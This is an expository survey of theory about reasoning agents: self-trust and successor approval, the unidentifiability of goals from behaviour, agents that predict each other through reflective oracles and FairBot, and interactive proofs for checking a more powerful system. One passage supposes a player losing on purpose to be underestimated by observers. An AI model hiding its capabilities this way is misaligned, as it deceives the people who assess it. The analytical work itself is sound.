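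Another proposal, model polymorphism, lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself about future decisions but not about the present one. It avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but covers only some of the agent's goals. If a copy in the same situation chooses an action that it has proved safe, an agent that sees this can't save time by choosing the same action. One commenter thought this restriction was right, because otherwise agents could keep relying on one another without any of them checking.

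Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) separates what an agent may act on from what it has proved true. An agent can then act on a theorem recorded in its notebook because it knows that a proof exists. But to approve a successor this way, the agent has to restrict the successor, for example by letting it think but not act, or by limiting which parts of its code it can rewrite.

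We can also avoid the theorem by weakening its assumptions. Löb's proof assumes that whenever T proves something, T can also prove that it has done so. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that don't always know what they know, and Löb's theorem doesn't follow for their beliefs. But these agents are confident only in particular beliefs for which they have strong evidence. They seem to lack the general confidence needed to approve a successor's reasoning in advance.

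Other proposals replace proof with probability. Fallenstein and Soares note that Paul Christiano's approach, presented in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, leads to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Logical inductors learn to trust their own future prices, but only in the limit. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a reasoner which estimates quantities from heuristic arguments could trust itself without running into Löb's theorem, but acknowledges that investigating this properly would require a much clearer idea of how such a reasoner works.

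Researchers also ask when desirable properties "tile". According to *Seeking Collaborators*, properties tile if an agent and a successor that both have them will avoid changing them. A theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport gives conditions for this, but assumes that the agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. This removes much of the original difficulty, because a successor can't reason better than such an agent. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* lets the agent mispredict its future choices. It finds that an error of a given size weakens the guarantee by the same amount, so the guarantee is fully restored only if the agent's errors shrink towards zero as it learns.

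The obstacle may also matter less for agents in the physical world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a proof about the environment depends on assumed probabilities, such as how likely the agent's observations and memories are to be accurate. The proof's conclusion is therefore no more reliable than a statistical calculation. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but think an agent would want proofs about its successor's code.

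### Whether behaviour reveals the goal

An agent that designs its successor has some control over the successor's goal, but someone who meets an unfamiliar agent may have only its behaviour to go by. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that goals are little help for prediction in that case. If a rabbit wants carrots only in the sense that it tends to eat them, they say, then predicting what it eats from what it wants is circular.

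But a summary of past behaviour can predict future behaviour without circularity, as Elo ratings do. The example of a robot in a labyrinth is a more worrying objection. The robot has learned to find a red square, and we assume that this is its goal. When it later gets access to red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had actually learned to prefer red ground. Everything it did in the labyrinth was consistent with both goals.

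Armstrong and Mindermann prove a stronger result. They assume that an observer knows an agent's entire policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. The observer then tries to explain the policy as the product of a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes any mistakes or biases. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, an explanation fits when

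p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The planner could, for example, ignore the reward and always produce that policy. More observations can't help identify the reward function, since the observer already knows the whole policy. A helper that doesn't know the reward function can't be safe from serious mistakes, because whatever it does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

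Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because several strange explanations are very simple. The agent might want nothing and just follow the policy. It might get a reward for doing whatever the policy says and plan only one step ahead. Or it might get a penalty for each of those actions and always seek the largest penalty. Each explanation consists of the policy and a few extra instructions. No explanation that fits can have a much lower Kolmogorov complexity than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy.

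We can also reverse any explanation while adding almost no complexity. An engine that has the goal of winning and chooses good moves behaves exactly like one that has the goal of losing and chooses the moves that serve that goal worst. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the explanations we would find reasonable are more complex than the strange ones, because a reasonable explanation has to specify the agent's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of human behaviour would have to include many such facts. These results also depend on measuring complexity in a reasonable programming language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

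People nevertheless often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. We can't learn these from observation alone, but a few might be enough to infer the rest from data. Assuming that agents usually choose better options and make mistakes at random works on some problems but fails when the mistakes are systematic. Dennett's intentional stance also starts by assuming that the agent is rational. We sometimes have other evidence, such as knowing that a company built a program to win at chess.

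The result is a bigger problem for identifying an agent's goals than for predicting its actions. All the explanations that fit a policy predict the same actions, so choosing the wrong one doesn't make the predictions worse. The choice matters if we want to help the agent get what it wants or improve its planning, because a better planner would make one of our two engines win more and the other lose.

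A bounded reasoner also can't use an explanation that contains the entire policy of a much larger agent. "It wants to win and plays well" is short enough to use and predicts the result. The reversed explanation, "it wants to lose and is bad at losing", is just as short and predicts the same result.

In practice, though, we see only part of an agent's behaviour, and two goals that fit everything we have seen may lead to different actions later, as with the robot and the paint. The problem gets worse if the agent knows someone is trying to infer its goals. A strong player who wanted people to underestimate it could lose a hundred games on purpose. To interpret those losses correctly, an observer would have to consider what the player expected observers to conclude.

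## Agents that predict each other

An agent's behaviour can depend on what others expect, unlike the next state of a planet or a cellular automaton. A strong player might lose on purpose because people are watching, for example. When an agent responds to a forecast of its behaviour, the forecast can affect whether it comes true. If two drivers meet on a narrow road and each expects the other to keep left, both keep left and the expectation comes true, and the same happens if each expects the other to keep right. In other situations every definite forecast makes itself false, so the reasoner can't correctly believe any of them.

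### An opponent who knows the forecast

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose a bounded reasoner is the matcher and always plays the side it thinks its opponent is more likely to choose. A larger opponent with a copy of the reasoner's program can run it to see which side it will play, then choose the other. The reasoner then loses every round, however good its program is. Putnam's diagonal sequence defeats a predictor in the same way, but someone has to construct it for that purpose, whereas an opponent in matching pennies produces such a sequence just by trying to win.

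The reasoner can do better by flipping a coin that the opponent can't foresee. It then wins half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does and however large it is. This result doesn't restrict the opponent's moves, which could be heads every time.

More computing power doesn't remove the difficulty if both players have it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two programs that have unlimited time and know each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. No other method could make both predictions right. If the matcher were going to play heads, a mismatcher who foresaw this would play tails, and a matcher who foresaw that would switch to tails. Halting oracles don't help, because each player would then have to predict a program with a halting oracle.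 The economist Ken Binmore had concluded in 1987 that a machine can't perfectly predict its opponents in a game it is also playing.

### Two devices that infer each other

In *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), the physicist David Wolpert proved a similar limit without assuming anything about computation. Each of his inference devices has a setup, which fixes the question it will answer, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. A device infers a yes-or-no fact if its conclusion always matches the fact under one setup ("Is it so?") and is always the opposite under another ("Is it not so?").

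Wolpert's theorem states that two devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. To prove it, write yes as 1 and no as −1, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be the two conclusions. Set up the first device to answer whether the second will conclude yes, and the second to answer whether the first will conclude no. If both are right, then

Y₁ = Y₂ and Y₂ = −Y₁,

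which is impossible. The first device is in the position of the matcher and the second in that of the mismatcher.

The theorem holds under any laws of physics, and it applies to devices with oracles as well as to ordinary computers. But it needs its condition on the setups. If something guaranteed that both devices always faced the same kind of question, both could always be right. Their conclusions would agree when both questions were "Will the other conclude yes?" and differ when both were "Will the other conclude no?"

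The theorem also allows one device to infer the other, so a large agent may be able to predict a small one that can't predict it. It rules out only perfect inference. Exactly one device is right in two of the four pairings of the two questions, and both can be right in the other two. If all four pairings are equally likely, the devices' average accuracy could be as high as 75%.

### The grain of truth problem

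In a repeated game, a Bayesian player updates its probabilities for the others' strategies after each round and plays whatever has the highest expected reward. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players learn to predict each other if each of them gives a positive probability, however small, to what the others actually do. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth. If the game repeats forever, the players then get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In a single round of matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 50%.

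The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies over which players can hold beliefs that give positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. If every player considers only strategies in the class, each player's best response to their beliefs must also be in the class, because the other players will face that best response.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains the best response to opponents from the same class. In each round of this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a higher score in that round whatever the other player does, but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Most strategies in the class cooperate until a fixed round, or until the other player defects,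 and then defect forever. One has no fixed round and defects only after the other player does. A player who believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies does best to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect, which is also a strategy in the class. But if we add tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

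*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why we can't simply add the missing strategy to the class that the other player considers. Doing so changes that player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may now be missing from the first player's class. Adding that response changes the first player's beliefs, and so on.

AIXI has this problem too, because none of the worlds it considers contains another AIXI. If two AIXIs interact, the universal prior's guarantee for prediction still holds, but Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't apply, and nothing guarantees that they will learn to respond well to each other.

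### Why large classes seemed impossible

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that four reasonable requirements conflict in games like matching pennies. Wyeth and colleagues summarise them:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class remains the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every randomised strategy in the class, there is also a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the randomised one gives more than some fixed probability.
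- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Matching pennies shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the matcher's best response to its beliefs is a deterministic strategy s. Since the class allows simple changes to strategies, the class contains a strategy for the mismatcher that always plays the opposite of s. Against this opponent, s loses every round. If the matcher learned to predict the opponent, its best response would be to match the opponent's moves and win, which contradicts the assumption that its best response is s.

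Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001 by adding a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff. A rational player has a reason to randomise only if two moves have exactly the same expected value. With these payoffs, an exact tie has probability zero, so the players choose definite moves. One player loses each round, and that player would have switched moves if they had predicted the other's. Foster and Young proved that, for almost all such payoffs, the players fail to predict each other and never reach an equilibrium.

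### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced, avoid the paradox by sometimes answering at random. A query consists of a program T and a number p between 0 and 1, and the question is whether T outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. T always outputs 0 or 1, but it may flip coins and may also query the oracle, even about itself. The oracle must follow three rules:

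- If T outputs 1 with a probability above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it can give either answer or choose at random.

A program L can do the opposite of its own forecast. It queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2, outputs 0 if the answer is yes, and outputs 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

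If r were below 1/2, L would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes and r would be 1, a contradiction. If r were above 1/2, L would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer no and r would be 0, also a contradiction. Therefore r must be 1/2. L then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

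The oracle's answers can also have odds other than 50/50. Suppose a program queries the oracle twice about itself, again with p = 1/2, and outputs 1 only if both answers are no. Each call gets a fresh random answer, so if r is the probability of a yes, the program outputs 1 with probability (1 − r)². This has to equal 1/2, so r is about 29%.

A consistent r exists for any program of this kind. Let f(r) be the probability that the program outputs 1 when the oracle answers yes with probability r. If f(1) is at least p, the oracle can always answer yes. If f(0) is at most p, it can always answer no. Otherwise, f(r) is above p at r = 0 and below p at r = 1. Because f is continuous, it must equal p for some r in between, and the third rule allows the oracle to answer yes with that probability r.

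A real oracle has to satisfy the rules for all programs at once, including programs that query it about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one exists by using an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used to prove that his equilibria exist. Their result also covers programs that might never finish. The oracle can treat the probability that a program never finishes as if it belonged to either output.

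Agents can choose their moves with a single query. Suppose an agent wants to compare heads with tails, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(1 + value of heads − value of tails)/2,

and queries the oracle about this program with p = 1/2. If heads has the higher value, the answer is yes, and the agent plays heads. In matching pennies, this means that the matcher plays heads if the opponent is more likely to play heads, and the mismatcher does the reverse. The only consistent outcome is that both get random answers and play heads half the time.

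Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium also results from some reflective oracle. Our two drivers would keep left with one oracle and right with another. The oracle therefore both makes predictions and determines which of several consistent outcomes the agents will reach.

### Worlds that contain agents of equal power

Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a class of worlds that solves the grain of truth problem. The class contains every world that a coin-flipping program with access to the oracle can produce, so it includes all computable worlds. Such programs can also compute a Bayesian mixture over the class and a best response to that mixture. An AIXI-like agent that uses this mixture therefore gives positive probability to worlds that contain other agents like itself.

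Wyeth and colleagues constructed a corresponding class of strategies and proved that it meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, a result the 2016 paper had only indicated. If the players know the game and repeat it forever, their play gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because Bayesian reasoning does not require a player to randomise.

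The construction avoids Nachbar's result because it doesn't meet the requirement about deterministic strategies. For example, one strategy in the class queries the oracle in round t about the move of the t-th program on a list, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class comes from some program on the list, so in at least one round it makes a move that this strategy never makes. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either, because the class is countable and the payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs so that two moves have exactly the same value.

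The players also need to know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the mismatcher always plays heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. The matcher could win every round by always playing heads, and the mismatcher could do so by predicting the matcher's pattern. Neither changes, because both started out nearly certain that any deviation would bring zero reward forever. A player can therefore give the true game positive probability and still never learn it, because it avoids the actions that would provide the evidence.

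Thompson sampling fixes this by making the players explore. From time to time, each player picks a world at random according to its current probabilities, and for a while does whatever would be best in that world. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this in a computable game, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1, even if they start out unaware that other players exist. The players may still be wrong about what would have happened after moves that nobody made.

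### What a limit-computable oracle is good for

All these strategies can be limit-computable because some reflective oracles are. Leike and colleagues describe a program that approximates one. At stage k, it looks for answers to the first k queries on a list, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2^−k. It checks them against the three rules by running the programs in those queries for k steps. If no acceptable answers extend those from the previous stage, it goes back and tries different ones. It revises the answers for each stage only finitely often, so they converge to a reflective oracle.

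A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs output, but it is much weaker than a halting oracle. If a limit-computable reflective oracle could decide the halting problem, a program could use it to calculate the oracle's own answer probabilities to within 1/3, which is enough to tell a definite yes from a definite no. The program could then do the opposite of what the oracle predicted it would do, without any randomness, and the oracle would have no consistent answer. The oracle can therefore exist only if the randomness in its answers keeps some information from programs.

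A real reasoner could run a program that approximates a reflective oracle ever more closely, but it would never know how wrong its current answers were. Whenever it stops, it is using an ordinary program that flips coins. A larger opponent can run the same program and calculate all its probabilities, so the reasoner is safe in matching pennies only if the approximation has brought its probability of playing heads close to 50%.

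The players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify, though they suggest it might make sense for members of a common culture. In this theory, two players with the same oracle are equals, however different their programs are. An opponent with a halting oracle could calculate a limit-computable reflective oracle's answers to any precision, and its behaviour could fall outside the class. Reflective oracles therefore show how equals can predict each other consistently, but not how a small agent can predict a much larger one that responds to its predictions.

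### Predicting oneself as part of the world

Most of these agents treat their own choices as separate from the world they predict. Wyeth and colleagues also apply their construction to Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. At each step, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will then act as its model of itself predicts.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which appeared in November 2025, goes further. Its agents have a single model of the whole universe, including themselves, so their own actions can be evidence about other agents. This matters most when the agents are alike. Suppose two copies of a program play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays each of them 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. If one copy believes that the other will make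 the same choice with probability c, its expected rewards are

cooperate: 2c
defect: c + 3(1 − c) = 3 − 2c.

Cooperating has the higher expected reward whenever c is above 75%. Evidential decision theory compares actions this way, recommending the one that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory holds the other copy's choice fixed, because neither copy can influence the other. Defecting then gives a reward 1 higher, whatever the other copy chooses.

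The paper argues that evidential reasoning is more natural for an agent that is part of the world, because its decision is one of the events it has to predict. The universal prior is also some reason to expect agents to resemble each other, since it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two copies of a million-bit program takes little more than a million bits to describe, while one with two unrelated programs of that length takes about two million.

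To let such agents predict each other consistently, the paper introduces an alternative to reflective oracles. Agents query this oracle about the probability that their own universal mixture gives to the next symbol. The mixture averages over programs that can also query the oracle, so the definition is circular, but the paper proves that a consistent solution exists. Programs that get stuck without producing an output contribute nothing to the mixture, whereas a reflective oracle can assign their missing probability to either output. The disadvantages are that all agents must start with the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

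In the long run, each agent's actions become nearly the best responses to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent may be convinced that departing from its habits would be evidence that it lives in a bad universe, so it never departs from them and never finds out that it is wrong.

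The agents are also uncomputable and rely on a shared oracle, which the paper describes as a form of "precomputed consistency". According to the paper, practical approximations will probably violate the grain of truth condition, but it leaves open how much accuracy they would lose.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, gives the clearest case in which mutual prediction works, and it needs no oracle to fix the outcome in advance. The paper studies programs that can read each other's code before playing a single round. One of them, FairBot, looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit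 it.

FairBot also cooperates with a copy of itself, though this is less obvious. If each program tried to simulate the other, neither would finish, but FairBot searches for a proof instead. Let φ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If Peano arithmetic proves φ, then FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so φ is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves φ. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. Two FairBots with different source code also cooperate, since the argument depends only on what the programs do.

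FairBot's search has no length limit, so no ordinary program can carry it out. When there is no proof, the search never ends, and FairBot would need something like a halting oracle to determine that it should defect. We can still easily calculate FairBot's action using provability logic, a simple logic for statements about what a formal system can prove.

The calculation goes through a series of levels. At level 0, every statement counts as provable. At each higher level, a statement counts as provable if it is true at all the levels below. If two programs choose their moves based only on what is provable about each other, their calculated moves stop changing after a few levels. These are the moves the programs actually make, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements.

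| Level | FairBot against FairBot | DefectBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 1 | cooperates | defects | defects |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | defects |

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays against itself, both copies cooperate at level 0, because everything counts as provable there. At level 1, "the other copy cooperates" counts as provable because it is true at level 0, the only lower level, so both cooperate again. The same happens at every higher level.

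Against DefectBot, FairBot also cooperates at level 0, since even the false statement that DefectBot cooperates counts as provable. But DefectBot defects at level 0, so from level 1 onwards this statement is no longer provable, and FairBot therefore defects. Level 0 corresponds to the nonstandard models of Peano arithmetic in which a proof of 0 = 1 exists. Peano arithmetic can't rule these models out, so although FairBot does defect against DefectBot, Peano arithmetic can't prove it.

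Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. For the second proof, PrudentBot can also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which rules out level 0 and lets it prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

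Andrew Critch later proved that versions of FairBot with a limit on the length of proofs also cooperate with each other, if the limit is large enough. These are ordinary programs that always finish. One of them could cooperate with a program far too large for it to run, as long as there is a short proof that the larger program will cooperate with it. For many large programs, no such proof fits within the limit, so the FairBot will defect even if the other program would have cooperated.

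### Arguments instead of simulations

Some people think that agents could coordinate in this way even if they are too far apart to affect each other. People who discuss this idea often imagine that each agent simulates the other. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch argues that it would work better for the agents to reason about each other using arguments, because arguments take less computation than simulations and don't lead to an endless series of simulations within simulations.

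James Payor gives a short argument of this kind. Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Suppose each member will cooperate if it can prove S, the statement "if x is provable, then x". If x is provable, then so is S, because S follows trivially from x. The members would then all cooperate, making x true. This proves that if x is provable, then x is true, which is S. Since S is provable, everyone cooperates. The steps don't depend on the members' size or on how they work, apart from the rule they all follow.

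That rule is also the weak point, because a reasoner can only guess how a distant agent makes decisions, whereas FairBot can read its opponent's code. The proof shows that agents who follow the rule will cooperate, but not whether any particular agent follows it. The reasoner might learn from a coarse model that most agents of some kind follow it, but agents that benefit from breaking it may not be rare. A larger agent might defect after predicting that the reasoner will cooperate. The reasoner could not simulate the larger agent to rule this out, and it would never observe the result.

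Many situations also have more than one outcome that agents could agree on. Mutual cooperation stands out in the prisoner's dilemma, but two agents dividing something could consistently expect almost any division, just as our drivers could expect either side of the road. A shared oracle would determine which division they expect, but distant agents have no obvious reason to share one. Without it, they would each have to find the same argument for the same division, though each would prefer arguments that gave it more.

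Causal decision theorists have the more basic objection that the reasoner gains nothing by cooperating, because its actual choice cannot affect what a distant agent does. Being FairBot does affect how other programs treat it, because they can read its code and respond to what they find. Evidential decision theorists reply that the reasoner's choice is still evidence about agents that reason as it does. Even on their view, with the payoffs above, the reasoner should cooperate only if it is more than 75% confident that the other agent's choice will match its own. Two copies of a program could be this confident. A small reasoner would need a good reason to think that a much larger agent decides as it does, and the difference in size is evidence against this.

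If the agents can communicate, the smaller one doesn't have to find all the arguments itself. The larger agent could send its code and a proof that it will cooperate, and checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding one.

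## Checking the claims of a more powerful system

Besides proofs, a small reasoner can sometimes check other answers that it could never have worked out. Suppose someone offers us a box that they claim is a halting oracle, as the aliens do in Dai's story. We type in a program, and the box displays either the number of steps the program takes to halt or the word "never".

If the box displays 5,000, we can run the program and see whether it stops at step 5,000. The same check works for any number, given enough time. If the box displays "never", running the program can refute the answer but can't confirm it, since the program might halt one step after we give up.

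### Refuting a claim without deriving its predictions

The claim that all the box's answers are right is also refutable. In *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, Kelly and Schulte (1995) say that a method refutes a hypothesis with certainty if it eventually rejects the hypothesis when it is false and never rejects it when it is true. No program can calculate all of a halting oracle's answers, so the method can't work in the obvious way, by deriving each prediction and comparing it with the data.

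We can test the box in rounds instead. In round k, we run the first k programs on some list for k steps each and reject the box if any result contradicts its answers. If the box is wrong about a program, that program either halts when it shouldn't or is still running when it should have stopped, and some round will reveal this.

The test works only because the box displays a number of steps. If it displayed only "halts", it could do so wrongly for a program that runs forever, and we would never find out. Kelly and Schulte prove a general result of this kind for hypotheses that fix every observation in advance, where only finitely many observations are possible at each stage. If a program can refute such a hypothesis with certainty, a program can also derive all its predictions.

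When there are infinitely many possible observations, the predictions can be even harder to derive than a halting oracle's answers. Kelly and Schulte show this using a result by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays about truth in arithmetic. For example, a device might label every sentence of arithmetic true or false, and name the smallest such number whenever it labels "there is a number with property P" true.

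We can check the device's simplest labels by calculation and the others against each other. If it labels "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes" false, it must also label "4 is not the sum of two primes" false, and likewise for 6, 8, and so on. Any device with a wrong label will eventually fail such a check, because the label on the simplest mislabeled sentence must conflict with a calculation or with the labels on simpler sentences. An ordinary program can carry out all these checks, although even a program with a halting oracle could not produce the labels.

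This method needs no prior probabilities, so it can keep a hypothesis that the universal prior rules out from the start. But it sets no limit on how long an error can go undetected, since a box could be right about the first billion programs and wrong about the next one.

### An impostor

An impostor could exploit this. For example, the aliens' box might hide an enormous computer that runs each program for up to 10^100 steps and displays "never" if the program hasn't halted by then. It would be wrong only about programs that halt later.

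A tester who can run fewer than 10^100 steps in total can't expose the impostor by running programs, because every number it displays is correct and every program it labels "never" will still be running when the tester has to stop. A computer running 10^18 steps a second since the universe began would have completed fewer than 10^36 steps.

Successful checks therefore don't help us decide between this impostor and a real oracle. If we first thought the impostor was ten times as likely, we should still think so after a million programs have halted exactly when the box said they would. The checks are evidence only against boxes that guess and impostors with lower limits. If the box displayed 10^150 for some program, we would know it wasn't this impostor. But we couldn't check the number by running the program, and a different impostor might have made it up.

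We can sometimes do better by reasoning about a program instead of running it. A program that counts to 10^200 and then stops obviously halts, so we know the impostor is wrong when it answers "never". An impostor that looked for short proofs as well as running programs would pass this test.

If we had the impostor's code, we could always catch it with a diagonal argument, by writing a program that does the opposite of what the impostor predicts it will do. But we have to guess the code, and each guess gives us a test for only one possible impostor. A real oracle would pass all these tests, but there would always be impostors we had not yet ruled out.

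The difference between a real halting oracle and an impostor may not matter if we ask only about small programs. An impostor that runs each program for BB(1,000) steps is right about every Turing machine with up to 1,000 states, since any that halts does so by then.

### Learning from questions

We can check many more of a more powerful system's claims if we can ask it follow-up questions. In the mid-1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited time questions a prover that may have unlimited computing power. The verifier can choose its questions at random. An honest prover must convince the verifier of a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover may convince it of a false claim with probability above 1/3. Repeating the process can make mistakes as rare as we like.

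*MIP\* = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two networks, each made of numbered points with links between some of them. The prover claims that no renumbering of the points turns one network into the other. For networks of 50 points, this claim covers about 3 × 10^64 renumberings, and nobody knows whether every true claim of this kind has a short written proof.

The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its numbers and asks the prover which network it was. A powerful prover can always tell if the networks differ in more than their numbering. If they don't, the shuffled network gives no clue, so any prover is right only half the time and has less than a one in a million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

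### Checking a sum

The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check the sum of an enormous number of terms. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) describes it for polynomials with any number of variables, but two are enough to show how it works. Let

g(x, y) = x + y + 2xy,

with all arithmetic modulo 101, so that we keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The prover claims that if x and y can each be 0 or 1, the four values of g add up to 6. They are 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the claim is true, but suppose the verifier wants to calculate g only once.

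1. The prover adds the values for y = 0 and y = 1 while leaving x open, and sends the result, 4x + 1. The verifier checks that this formula gives 1 when x is 0 and 5 when x is 1, which add up to 6.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 7. The formula gives 29, so the prover is now committed to the claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 29.
3. The prover sends 15y + 7 as the formula for g(7, y). The verifier checks that its values for y = 0 and y = 1, which are 7 and 22, add up to 29.
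4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 5. The formula gives 82. The verifier calculates g(7, 5) = 7 + 5 + 70 = 82, and accepts the original claim.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 7. It can't send the true formula, 4x + 1, because its values add up to 6. It could send 5x + 1, whose values, 1 and 6, add up to 7. But two different lines meet in at most one point, even modulo a prime such as 101. The false formula agrees with the true one only at x = 0, which the verifier picks with probability 1/101.

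If the verifier picks x = 7, the false formula gives 36 instead of 29, and the prover has to defend another false sum. It could send 22y + 7, which gives 7 at y = 0 and 29 at y = 1 and so adds up to 36, but this agrees with the true formula only at y = 0. If the verifier then picks y = 5, the false formula gives 117, which is 16 modulo 101, while the verifier's own calculation gives 82, so the verifier rejects the claim. In each of the two rounds, a false formula matches the true one for at most one of the 101 values the verifier could pick, so the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. Three independent repetitions reduce this to less than one in 100,000.

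With m variables, none raised to a power above d, and a prime p, the chance that the verifier accepts a false sum is at most md/p. The protocol saves little work with two variables, but a sum over 300 variables has 2^300 terms, or about 2 × 10^90. The verifier needs only 300 rounds to check that sum and evaluates the polynomial only once.

A sum of this kind can express a claim about every case. Suppose the prover claims that no setting of 300 switches satisfies some logical formula. We can turn the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for settings that satisfy it and 0 for the rest, for example by writing "a and b" as ab and "not a" as 1 − a. The claim is true exactly when this polynomial sums to zero over all settings. If the prime is larger than 2^300, a nonzero sum stays nonzero modulo the prime, and the chance of error is negligible for any formula short enough to write down. The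 verifier can become almost certain of a claim about 10^90 cases without examining any of them.

### What one prover can establish

IP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers a verifier can check by questioning one prover, in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than some power of that length, however long it takes. Shamir (1990), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that the two classes are the same. One problem in the class is whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves, even if the verifier could not explore every way to play it.

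With only one prover, a verifier can't check claims outside this class. Lecture notes from UMass explain that a program could calculate the best possible prover's chance of convincing the verifier by going through every possible conversation. This might take an extremely long time, but the program can reuse the same memory for each conversation.

Shamir's theorem lets a verifier confirm some of the box's "never" answers. A program confined to a million bits of memory must either halt or repeat itself within 2^1,000,000 steps, so another program can determine which using only slightly more memory. The verifier can therefore check the answer by questioning the box, in time that depends on a power of a million instead of 2^1,000,000.

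A real halting oracle could act as the prover. To learn one bit of the prover's reply, we would write a program that calculates the reply and halts only if that bit is 1. We would then ask the box whether the program halts. An impostor that couldn't finish these calculations would give some wrong replies, and the verifier would probably catch it.

Shamir's protocol can be impractical for the prover. According to MIT's notes, the prover may need time that grows exponentially with the memory used by the computation being checked, even if the computation is short. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum later found a protocol that avoids this for computations that many processors working in parallel could finish in a few stages. The prover's time is at most some power of the computation's size, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

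### Several provers

A verifier can check still more by questioning two provers who may plan together beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the provers claim that we can divide the points of a network into two groups so that at least 90% of its links run between the groups. The verifier picks a link at random. For each prover, it then picks one of the link's two ends at random and asks which group that point is in. The provers' answers must match if they were asked about the same point and differ otherwise.

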